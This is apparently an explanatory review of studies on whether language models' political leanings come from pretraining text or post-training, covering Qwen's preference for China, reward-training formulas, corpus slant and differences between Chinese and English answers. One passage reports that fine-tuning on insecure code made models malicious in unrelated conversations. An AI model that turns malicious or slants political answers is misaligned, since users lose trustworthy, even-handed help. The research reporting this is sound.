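GLM, a Chinese assistant, began every answer with a new line, so the probability of "A" or "B" as the next token was almost zero, which looked like a refusal. Yi, another Chinese assistant, often began with an opening bracket. Bladon and Bent supplied these characters themselves and then measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the token that followed. Without this correction, Yi seemed to have moved towards China in post-training, when it had in fact moved away.

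### What Alibaba's training can explain

According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba pretrained the models on 18 trillion tokens. It then fine-tuned them on over a million example answers and ran two stages of preference optimisation, the second with a reward model that scored qualities such as truthfulness, harmlessness and "debiasing". The team lists improvements from fine-tuning in areas such as mathematics, coding and long answers, but none related to China or politics. The team may have used political examples without mentioning them. The shift could also be a side effect of training for something else, and Bladon and Bent say they can't tell from their data whether it was deliberate.

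A model that learned mostly from Chinese text and still came out neutral on China would be strong evidence against the view that pretraining text decides a model's political values. Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's corpus as mainly Chinese, but the Qwen Team's description of the pretraining data gives no breakdown by language. The base model also isn't a product of web text alone, because Alibaba used its earlier assistants to filter the corpus and write some of it.

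The neutral base model is also consistent with the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues, who asked about China's leaders and political system, mainly in Chinese. Bladon and Bent asked about invented disputes between countries. A model could be even-handed about an airspace incident between China and Canada and still describe Chinese elections much as a state newspaper would.

### How strong Qwen's preference is

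Qwen preferred China on every subject tested, with scores ranging from +0.54 in scenarios about technology disputes to +4.95 in those about sovereignty. The preference remained under three other wordings of the question. The assistants' prompts, unlike the base models', had opened with a sentence acknowledging valid perspectives on both sides, but adding or removing this sentence hardly changed the gap between the base and assistant versions.

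An instruction to be neutral had more effect. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer "as neutrally as possible", its score on the "more justified" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, or from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The preference kept 44% of its strength on this question and 64% on the "less justified" question, so their statement that more than half of it survived is true only of the second.

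Asking for reasons weakened the preference further. Bladon and Bent had each assistant write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Qwen's odds in favour of China fell from 18:1 to a little over 2:1, and its actual choices split almost evenly between the two countries. It tended to pick option B and defend whichever country was there. When China was option B, Qwen wrote that China's action seemed more justified. When the countries were swapped, it argued for Indonesia. The preference was still visible in the probabilities, but a user reading the answers would hardly have noticed it.

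The same change pushed GLM, another Chinese model, from near neutral to odds of almost 12 to 1 against China. The direction of the preference was the same under both methods for all seven assistants except Baichuan, which was close to neutral both times. The strength of the preference often differed between the methods.

To check whether the models were only repeating facts about real countries, Bladon and Bent also tested them on eight invented country names. Four sounded Chinese, English, Arabic or Slavic, and the others had no obvious origin. Qwen rated Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest, at +0.88, and English-sounding Bretherland lowest, at −1.03. Mistral rated Bretherland highest and put Zhaodong well below neutral. Zhaodong has no foreign policy to learn about, so the preference must depend on the name's apparent origin. Qwen rated the real China much higher, at +2.91, so what it learned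 about the country may still account for much of that preference. The association between Zhaodong and China presumably comes from pretraining, even if post-training added the preference.

### Whether models favour the developer's country

Bladon and Bent's broader claim is that post-training moves a model in the direction of its developer's country or region. Six of the seven models fit, with Yi as the exception. This could easily be chance. If each model were equally likely to move either way, there would be 128 possible outcomes, and at least six models would fit in 8 of them. A two-sided test also counts the 8 outcomes in which at least six move the opposite way, which gives p = 16/128 = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A second test, which accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032.

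The second test meets the usual standard for statistical significance, but two of its seven data points are doubtful. Mistral's base version almost never answered A or B in English, so its shift can't be measured reliably. GLM's base version scored −1.47, or odds of more than 4 to 1 against China, and its preferences between countries varied far more than any other base model's. Bladon and Bent can't confirm that the base version Zhipu released had only pretraining. They therefore exclude GLM from their claim that base models are near neutral, but count its shift among the six that support their claim about developers. Without GLM and Mistral, four of five models fit the claim about developers, and the first test gives p = 0.375.

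They also count Western models generously. Every shift is measured by how much a model favours China, so Llama, Gemma and Mistral fit the pattern if they move away from China, whether or not they move towards their own countries. These three assistants disfavoured China most when its opponent was Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least when its opponent was the United States. The opposite would be more likely if Meta and Google had trained their models to prefer America. The result looks more like a bias against China than a bias towards the home country, and it could have several causes.

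Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan's score was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, GLM's was slightly negative, and Yi disfavoured China against Canada, France and Indonesia, though not against Japan or the United States. All four companies operate under Chinese law, so the law alone doesn't explain why Qwen differs from the rest.

The scenarios may understate what Chinese developers do. Bladon and Bent wanted disputes that would work equally well with the countries' roles reversed, which ruled out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the topics on which they expect Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest. They also dropped an early DeepSeek model because its base version gave nearly the same scores to the "more justified" and "less justified" questions, a sign that it was responding to something other than the question.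 The remaining models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

### The language of the prompt

Post-training might also give a model different preferences in different languages. Mistral's assistant favoured France only when the prompt was in French, where its odds for France were almost 7 times its odds in English (a log-odds difference of 1.91). However, Bladon and Bent can't show that post-training created this difference, because the base version so rarely answered A or B in English.

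They had also expected Chinese prompts to make models more favourable to China. This happened in five of the seven assistants, which is well within chance (p = 0.45). In the more relevant test, the assistants did not change with the language reliably more than their base models did (p = 0.66), though a test on seven models could miss a real effect. But if a base model already answers differently in Chinese and English, its pretraining corpus is the more likely cause, which supports the rival view.

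Qwen, by contrast, favored China less in Chinese. Its score for China was +3.09 when the scenario and question were both in English, and +1.86 when both were in Chinese. Mistral's score rose from −3.02, or about 20 to 1 against China, to −0.07, or nearly even. Bladon and Bent also varied the language of the scenario and the question separately, and they attribute nearly all of Mistral's change to the scenario. A Chinese scenario with an English question gave −0.03, which supports their reading. But an English scenario with a Chinese question gave −1.09, so changing only the question's language produced almost two-thirds of the change.

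Claude translated the scenarios, using the style of the state news agency Xinhua for Chinese and of Agence France-Presse for French. A model that answered differently in Chinese may have been responding to the language or to the style of official news, and the results don't show which.

### Installed or made readable

Qwen is the best evidence that post-training can create a preference. Its base version gave A and B a combined probability of 0.998, so unlike Mistral's, it was choosing one of the two letters. But its choice may not have depended on the countries, because a base model that always chose the first option would also score close to zero when averaged over both orders. In that case, post-training might have trained it to answer based on the countries, and so revealed a preference for China that it had already learned from its corpus.

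Bladon and Bent think Qwen's results suggest that post-training installed a preference. For the other models, they acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training installed a preference or made an existing bias readable. Settling this would take a probe that works equally well on a model that only continues text and on one that answers questions.

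## The view that post-training selects from what the text supplies

A third view is that the base model learns many political voices from its corpus, and post-training makes one of them the assistant's default. The others remain in the model, and the wording or language of a question can bring one out. On this view, DeepSeek wrote of a "special military operation" in Russian but not in English because the Russian question brought out a voice that post-training had made less likely but had not removed.

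### From formats to characters

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early form of this idea, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a large LLaMA base model on just 1,000 example answers, with no preference optimisation. In 43% of comparisons, human raters judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's. Only 13 of the examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

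Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", because models kept improving at tasks such as mathematics and coding as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. The dispute was partly about words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that terms such as "knowledge" had no precise definition, and proposes a formal one. In any case, the hypothesis was about knowledge and format, so it did not directly address political positions, which are neither.

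*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, describes a version of this view that does cover values. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and other AI systems. Each post-training example is then evidence about which kind of character the assistant is. Suppose a developer trains a model on answers that support rent control. If people who write such answers also tend to support higher taxes, the model should shift towards supporting them too, even without any training examples about tax.

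Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating for example that the United States had 38 states. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that encodes being an AI assistant, and the same direction already existed in the base models. These results do not concern politics, and Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

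According to *the persona selection model*, post-training leaves a range of possible characters, and the conversation narrows that range further. A second experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, in which models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, provides some support for this. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same from one writing task to another, but the rates at which they traded outcomes, such as lives in one region against lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. That looks more like one default character with variations than a set of unrelated characters.

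### The formula for reward training

Preference optimisation makes this idea precise. Training raises the scores a reward model gives the assistant's answers, but the developer usually subtracts a penalty if those answers drift from the starting model's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the ideal solution would be to always give the highest-scoring answer, whatever the starting model had learned.

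For a given question, let:

- y be a possible answer;
- p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives y;
- p(y) be the probability after training;
- r(y) be the reward model's score for y;
- β be a positive number that sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.

Training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)].

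The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if training has changed nothing and grows as p moves away from p₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

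r(y) − (1/β) (log [p(y) / p₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log p(y) = log p₀(y) + β r(y) + c, where c is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the formula this way. Many other papers use β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here.

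To compare two answers, A and B, divide p(A) by p(B). Z cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log [p(A) / p(B)] = log [p₀(A) / p₀(B)] + β [r(A) − r(B)].

The log-odds of one answer over another after training equal the log-odds before training plus a reward term. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and the trained model as the updated belief. Marks and colleagues describe post-training in the same way, but apply the update to characters instead of answers.

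The reward term can be very large. Reward models usually assume that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 55% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically give the penalty a weight between 0.01 and 0.1, so β is between 10 and 100. At β = 10, the reward term is 2, and this narrow majority makes a neutral model favour A by more than 7 to 1. A majority of only about 58% would produce a shift the size of Qwen's. If 80% of raters prefer A, the term is 13.9, and the neutral model comes to favour A by about a million to one.

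At that size, "selection" is a loose description, because the same term would raise the probability of an answer from one in a million in the starting model to one in two. The formula only rules out creating an answer that had a probability of exactly zero, and language models give almost any text some tiny probability.

### Three invented cases

Suppose A is an answer that favours a government, B is one that criticises it, and the model always gives one or the other. The reward term is +2 throughout.

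| Starting model | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Chance of A before | Chance of A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | +2 | 50% | 88% |
| Critical of the government | −2 | 0 | 12% | 50% |
| Bilingual, asked in English | −1 | +1 | 27% | 73% |
| Bilingual, asked in Chinese | +1 | +3 | 73% | 95% |

The same training makes the neutral model partisan and the critical model neutral. Someone who tested only the finished assistants would miss that the critical model's neutrality comes from two slants that cancel.

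In the bilingual model, post-training made the answers more favourable in both languages. The starting model explains why they are more favourable in Chinese than in English, because the gap was 2 both before and after post-training. Both rival views can therefore be right about different questions, since Waight and colleagues measured the effect of the text and Bladon and Bent measured the effect of post-training.

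A gap that persists in log-odds can still shrink in percentage points. In the table, the difference between Chinese and English falls from 46 percentage points to 22, so a study that counted answers would report that post-training had halved it. With a reward term of 13.9, both languages would round to 100% and users would notice no gap. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two answers earn equal rewards, training doesn't change their relative odds. An assistant whose raters were evenly split on a political question would therefore keep its initial lean.

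### Where the formula stops applying

The starting model in the formula is usually one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, rather than the base model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, measures the penalty from such a model, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes this as standard practice. Supervised fine-tuning has no penalty of this kind. It makes the example answers more probable, and with enough training it could replace the base model's log-odds instead of adding to them. The formula therefore can't explain why the slant survived in Waight and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, which used only supervised fine-tuning.

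Real training also falls well short of the ideal solution. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports how often trained models gave a higher probability to the answer raters preferred. For Zephyr 7B, a model trained with DPO, the figure was 54% after adjusting for the answers' length. Perfect training would have produced about 98%, the median over a range of β values. The paper also reports that DPO rarely reverses the order in which the starting model ranks two answers. If political answers behave the same way, the starting model has more influence than the formula implies.

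Other departures come from the software and the limits of the network. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that some common ways of coding the penalty are biased, and that one of them made training collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model may be unable to represent the ideal solution when answers are graded only as right or wrong. If the penalty is also weak, training tends to push the model towards a handful of answers.

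The reward term may also differ between languages, for example if a company collects most of its ratings in English. Bladon and Bent's data allow a rough check. If the reward term is the same in both languages, post-training should leave each model's gap between Chinese and English unchanged. On average the gap grew by only 0.20, but for individual models it changed by between 0.48 and 2.04, in either direction. Mistral had the largest change but also the least reliable base score. Qwen's gap went from +0.13 to −0.99. Bladon and Bent suggest that Qwen already favoured China so strongly in English that Chinese could push it no higher. But log-odds have no upper limit, and a ceiling wouldn't explain why the gap reversed, whereas post-training that worked differently in the two languages would. The two terms may not be fully independent, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models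 inherit some values from their own base models.

### What the view rules out

A view that allows any mixture of text and post-training seems able to explain any result. A reader raised a similar objection in the online discussion of the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues support that model with the finding that training models to write insecure code also made them malicious in unrelated conversations, and their explanation is that malicious people write such code. The reader replied that most insecure code comes from careless, well-meaning programmers, so the persona selection model would have seemed to fit just as well if the trained models had stayed harmless. One of the post's writers answered that the training examples were too blatant to look like carelessness. The reader accepted that the bird names result was harder to explain away, but still wanted advance predictions.

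For political values, researchers can make such predictions, because they can measure a model's log-odds before training it. The selection view would be in trouble if any of the following happened:

- Two starting models differed by 2 log-odds on a question, and the same reward training removed the difference.
- Training on one issue moved answers on other issues in directions unrelated to how those opinions go together in the corpus.
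- An assistant kept the same stance in every language and writing task, although its base model's stance varied widely.

Only the test with two starting models follows from the formula, and it assumes that training comes close to the ideal solution. The other two follow from the idea that post-training selects a character. To compare languages, researchers would also have to measure the reward directly, for instance by having the reward model score translations of the same answers. If they inferred a separate reward term for each language from the results, the formula would fit any outcome.

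The three views make different predictions on five points.

| | The text decides | Post-training decides | Post-training selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Lean the way their corpus leans | Have no consistent lean | Lean differently depending on the prompt, around an average set by the corpus |
| Language of the question | The base model has a gap, and the assistant keeps it | The gap appears or changes in post-training | The gap stays the same in log-odds if post-training treats the languages equally |
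| Developer's country | Matters only through the choice of corpus | Matters even when the corpus is the same | Shifts models away from starting points that their corpora set |
| Steps of post-training | None moves values much | Any step with political content can move them | A few examples can bring out a common voice, and preference optimisation then strengthens it |
| Retraining | The old slant mostly survives | The new values replace the old ones | Common positions are easy to train in and rare ones harder, and prompts can still bring out the old voice |

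It is hard to distinguish the post-training view from the selection view by testing base models alone, because the many views in the training text can average out to no consistent lean. Retraining is a better test. If post-training can give a model any values, an unusual combination of positions should take no more training to instill than a familiar one. If post-training selects from what the text supplies, a combination that few people in the corpus hold should take more.

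## Whether a model has political leanings before post-training

If pretraining text determines a model's politics, the base model should already share that text's political leaning. Because a base model continues text instead of answering, researchers usually test this with multiple-choice questions and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. Most base models assign one letter a higher probability, but often for reasons unrelated to the question.

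### Why base models are hard to question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which collects facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance. How widely Americans' answers are spread varies greatly by question. They split almost evenly on sex, for example, but most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each base model, however, spread its probability about equally widely on every question. Much of the variation between models came from how strongly they favoured whichever answer was labelled A. After the researchers averaged over the possible orders of the options, base models of all sizes gave every answer nearly the same probability.

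The post-trained models' answers varied more by question but were still closer to random than to the census. GPT-4 matched real people best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that answers poll questions at random can look politically moderate. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models' opinions best matched those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers in those polls came closest to an even split between the options, so a model that chose at random would match them too.

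A model that always picks the same option can also appear to hold an extreme position. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about 0 on the Political Compass's economic axis and +4.36 on its social axis, well into the authoritarian half. Averaging over different orders of the options removes this artefact, but it also gives every model that ignores the content the same score near the centre. The smallest model in the study got that score in every condition.

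A score near zero can therefore mean that a model has no preference, or that the test failed to detect one. Asking the same question in several wordings helps a little in telling these apart. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave models politicians' posts from X and asked in five wordings whether they supported or opposed each post. The models could also answer "neutral" or "not sure". Agreement between wordings was 57% to 61% for three base models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and 50% to 62% for their post-trained versions, so post-training did not reliably make the answers more consistent.

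This is partly because post-training made neutral answers more common, raising them from 3% to 22% of Gemma's answers, from 0% to 11% of Llama's and from 5% to 16% of Qwen's. A model that switches between "support" and "neutral" counts as inconsistent even if it never changes sides. When Osman and colleagues left out the neutral and unsure answers, post-training raised Qwen's agreement from 63% to 70% and Llama's from 70% to 74%, and left Gemma's at 68%.

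A model that supported every post would answer consistently across wordings even if it had no political position, so consistency doesn't prove that the base models had one. DictaLM, an Israeli assistant in the same study, never opposed any political group. A test needs statements with opposite meanings to detect this kind of indiscriminate support.

### Political text in open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used such statements in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and also measured the politics of the models' training text. The study's 2026 revision covers three models with public pretraining corpora that don't overlap: OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B.

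The researchers drew random samples from each corpus, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered everything without an evident lean, from chemistry to balanced reporting. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's label.

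| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT examples | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
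| DPO pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six corpora. The sampling error is small (the 95% interval for the ratio in Dolma 3 is 1.73 to 1.82), but the classifier's mistakes, which the interval leaves out, are a bigger problem. On American news articles labelled by people, the classifier correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones. If it made the same errors on the corpora, it undercounted left-leaning text more than right-leaning text, and the true surplus of left-leaning text is larger than measured.

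Neutral documents mislabelled as partisan could push the ratio either way. The classifier gave a partisan label to 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be much lower across Dolma 3, since only 6% of its documents got a partisan label. But neutral documents are so common there that a rate of 2% would account for about a third of the documents labelled partisan. The instructions to the classifier also defined the two sides in American terms, such as "estate tax" versus "death tax", although many of the political documents are about Indian elections and the Middle East.

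Ceron and colleagues also looked at where documents came from by matching their web addresses to 94 popular American news sites. Left-leaning sites supplied 85% of the matched documents in Dolma 3 and 86% in RefinedWeb. Because 74 of the 94 sites (79%) counted as left-leaning, a corpus that took equally from every site would have looked almost as lopsided. Both methods show a left-leaning surplus, but its size remains uncertain.

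### Scoring a model's stances

To find the models' own stances, the researchers took 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. They used six versions of each statement: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined each version with 12 sets of instructions, making 72 prompts per statement, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt, for up to 2,160 answers per statement from every model.

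If A is the number of answers that agree with a statement and D the number that disagree, the stance score is

(A − D) / (A + D).

The score runs from −1 if the model always disagrees to +1 if it always agrees. Each statement is also labelled with the policy it supports or opposes, so agreeing that childcare should be free counts as support for a larger welfare state. Averaging over the statements gives a model's stance on each of eight policy issues.

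Suppose a base model agrees with the childcare statement in 60 of 100 answers, and the assistant made from it agrees in 95 of 100. Their scores are (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2 and (95 − 5) / 100 = 0.9. Both lean towards free childcare, but the base model's answers often contradict each other. Post-training has made the answers more consistent without changing their direction.

The first model's score of 0.2 could reflect a weak preference, or the same preference as the assistant's, measured by a bad test. If the base model answered exactly as the assistant does on two of the nine prompts and at random on the other seven, it would also score 2/9 × 0.9 = 0.2. In that case, post-training might have taught the model only to answer questions.

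In log-odds, the same change from 60% to 95% agreement is a very large shift, from 0.41 (odds of 1.5 to 1) to 2.94 (19 to 1). That increase of 2.5 is about four-fifths the size of Qwen's 3.06 shift towards China in post-training. A researcher who looked only at the direction of the leaning would say that post-training changed nothing.

The real base models resembled the first of the invented ones. In the original version of the study, which used OLMo 2 instead of OLMo 3, they leaned weakly but mostly in the same direction. They supported environmental protection, a larger welfare state and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics. Pythia differed on migration, slightly favouring restrictions. OLMo 2's post-trained versions took broadly the same sides more consistently, and Ceron and colleagues report very similar patterns for OLMo 3.

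This is fairly good evidence that base models lean left on policy. A habit of picking one letter or always agreeing would be unlikely to produce the same left-leaning pattern across separate model families, paraphrases and reversed statements. The evidence is weaker on how strongly they lean, because inconsistent answers bring every score closer to zero.

### What the correlation can show

Ceron and colleagues also argue that models' stances follow those of their training text. They had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether each political document supported or opposed each of the eight policies, then scored the corpus as they had scored the models. In the Dolma sample for OLMo 2, for instance, 1,513 documents supported more environmental protection and 376 opposed it, for a score of 0.60, while 413 supported restricting migration and 588 opposed it, for a score of −0.17.

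These scores also depend on the classifier. On 200 documents with human labels, 78% of the stances GPT-5.4 mini reported were correct, and it found 84% of the stances present. In an earlier version of the study, which used a less accurate classifier, the pretraining corpora leaned against an open foreign policy, but in the newer counts they lean in favour of it.

Across pairs of a model and a training dataset, the average correlation is 0.88, where 1 would mean that a model's stances rise and fall exactly in line with the text's. This looks impressive, but each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy. A standard way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to

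z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. For r = 0.88, z is 1.38, and with eight points the 95% margin is 1.96/√5 = 0.88. The interval for z therefore runs from 0.50 to 2.25, and converting back gives correlations from 0.46 to 0.98. This is a rough guide, since 0.88 is an average of several correlations. For Pythia the correlation is 0.66, and the same calculation gives an interval from −0.08 to 0.93, which includes zero.

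The left usually supports four of the eight policies: environmental protection, welfare, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. The right usually supports the other four, which are free markets, law and order, tight public finances and restrictions on migration. A hypothetical left-wing model that scored +1 on the first four and −1 on the rest would correlate with the OLMo 2 Dolma sample at 0.93, higher than the real models' average, without having learned anything from Dolma. A correlation of 0.88 therefore mostly reflects that both the models and the text lean left, and is weak evidence of whether a model has picked up its corpus's particular mix of opinions.

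A match between a model's politics and its pretraining corpus doesn't show which stage of training produced them. In the counts for OLMo 2, the pretraining corpus and both post-training datasets are on the same side of all eight policies. The corpus's scores correlate at about 0.93 with those of the SFT data and 0.99 with those of the DPO data, so a model that took its politics entirely from post-training would still closely match its pretraining corpus. Post-training can't explain the result for Falcon's and Pythia's base models, which had none, but those models also answered less consistently.

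Comparing model families is a poor test of whether pretraining text causes a model's political stances, because their corpora are so alike. RefinedWeb and the Pile share no documents, yet their stances correlate at 0.997, and the average correlation for all pairs of pretraining corpora is 0.96. Falcon's answers would fit the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, about as well as they fit Falcon's own corpus, RefinedWeb. This similarity may explain why models from different developers often have similar politics. A test of cause needs corpora that disagree, so the experiments that retrained one model on left-wing or right-wing text, or on Chinese state news, are better evidence.

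### Why another study found neutral base models

Bladon and Bent seem to contradict this, since they found almost no preference between countries in most base models. Some of the conflict comes from different definitions of neutral. Their base models' log-odds scores for China range from −0.15 to −0.73, excluding GLM, whose base version may not be a pure base model. A model scoring −0.73 chooses China about a third of the time, which is a stance score of roughly −0.35. Ceron and colleagues would call that a weak stance against China, and all six models lean against China.

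A base model's political leaning probably also depends on the topic. People who write about welfare or migration usually argue for a position, and if most of them favour one side, a base model can learn to produce text that favours it too. A corpus contains few arguments about invented disputes between countries, so the model has less of a pattern to learn.

The choice of models could also explain part of the difference, since the two studies have no model in common. Bladon and Bent's models include four from Chinese companies, while all three in the other study were trained mainly on English text. Falcon and Pythia are also older than most models now in use. Running both sets of questions on the same base models would show whether the topic or the model explains more of the difference. Researchers would still need a test that doesn't depend on the models' answers to find out whether a neutral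 score hides a preference.

### Tests that don't ask for an answer

One alternative is to measure how well a model predicts political text, the task that pretraining prepares it for. The usual measure is perplexity. If a text has N tokens and the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

If the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

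*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) compared ten models on texts from political parties in 37 languages. The models had higher perplexity on texts from far-right and nationalist parties than on texts from social-democratic ones. The scores of base and post-trained models were highly correlated, and Lerner and Yvon conclude that this unequal treatment comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly affects it.

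Measuring how well a model predicts each party's texts avoids the problem of getting a base model to answer questions, and it provides the clearest support from base models for the view that training text determines political values. But a text can also be hard to predict because its vocabulary or style is unusual, or because little of the corpus resembles it, and the parties' texts may differ in these ways as well as in their politics. A model can also predict a nationalist speech well and still argue against it when a user asks for its opinion. The high correlation between base and post-trained models therefore shows that post-training preserves what a model learned about how parties write, which it could do while reversing the stance of the assistant's answers.

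*The Neutral Mask* (2026) identified directions in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that correspond to partisan content, such as progressive advocacy. It then added a multiple of one of these directions to that activity while the model was writing, a technique known as steering. With strong steering towards progressive advocacy, the base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The same steering did not have this kind of effect on the post-trained version's text. On a prompt about cooking steak, both versions gave essentially the same advice with or without steering, so the directions seem to be specific to politics.

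The researchers argue that partisan structure survives post-training but no longer controls what the model writes. Their evidence for the second claim is stronger. For the first, they used a partisan score, which rose by the same amount in both versions of the model. But adding a fixed direction raises that score by a fixed amount regardless of how the model processes it, so the two increases had to match.

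The base model's continuations show that it learned a progressive way of writing during pretraining and that this could shape its text, but not that it wrote this way by default. A model that had learned conservative and progressive voices equally could respond to steering in the same way.

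## Whether one model's politics change with the language of the question

Researchers can compare one assistant's answers in two languages instead of questioning a base model. The model's weights are the same in Chinese and English, so a difference between the answers can't come from the differences in size, developer and training method that complicate comparisons between models. The simplest explanation is that people write different things in the two languages and the model learned both.

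But post-training may have moved the answers further in one language than in the other. Let G be the log-odds of an answer that favours a government over one that criticises it when the question is in Chinese, minus the same log-odds when it is in English. Under the formula for preference optimisation,

G after = G before + (d_Chinese − d_English) / w,

where w is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model (1/β in the earlier notation), and d is the reward model's score for the favourable answer minus its score for the critical one in that language. If d is the same in both languages, the whole gap was there before this stage. If the developer rewarded criticism mainly in English, the last term is positive, and the assistant will have a gap even if Chinese and English writers agree completely. A gap in a finished assistant is therefore a reason to suspect the training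 text, but not proof.

### China's government in Chinese and in English

In the Llama 2 experiment, Chinese state news changed the model's answers more in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial assistants, using blind comparisons of paired answers. Translation might make an answer sound more or less favourable, so raters sometimes saw a translation of the Chinese answer and sometimes a translation of the English one.

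The team preregistered the test with human raters, which used GPT-3.5's answers from November 2023. The raters chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time on the 70 questions about China and 52.8% of the time on the 191 questions about other subjects.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to judge answers from OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus to judge those from Anthropic's. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For both companies, the more capable model showed this difference more often.

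Answers about the British and American governments showed no clear pattern, so the models weren't simply more positive about everything in Chinese. For several models, the Chinese answer was also more favorable to Russia and North Korea, in between 53.5% and 77.8% of comparisons. Both countries' governments are on good terms with Beijing, so we would expect this result if the models had learned from Chinese news coverage of foreign affairs.

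Questions that researchers write may not resemble what people ask, so the team repeated the test with 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, 30% sought information or an opinion. Another 50% asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, so a slant in that text can reach people who never used the chatbot.

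Waight and colleagues repeated the audit on newer models in 2026. Every model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English, and the newer ones' Chinese answers tended to be even more favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most pro-China answers of nine models in both languages.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

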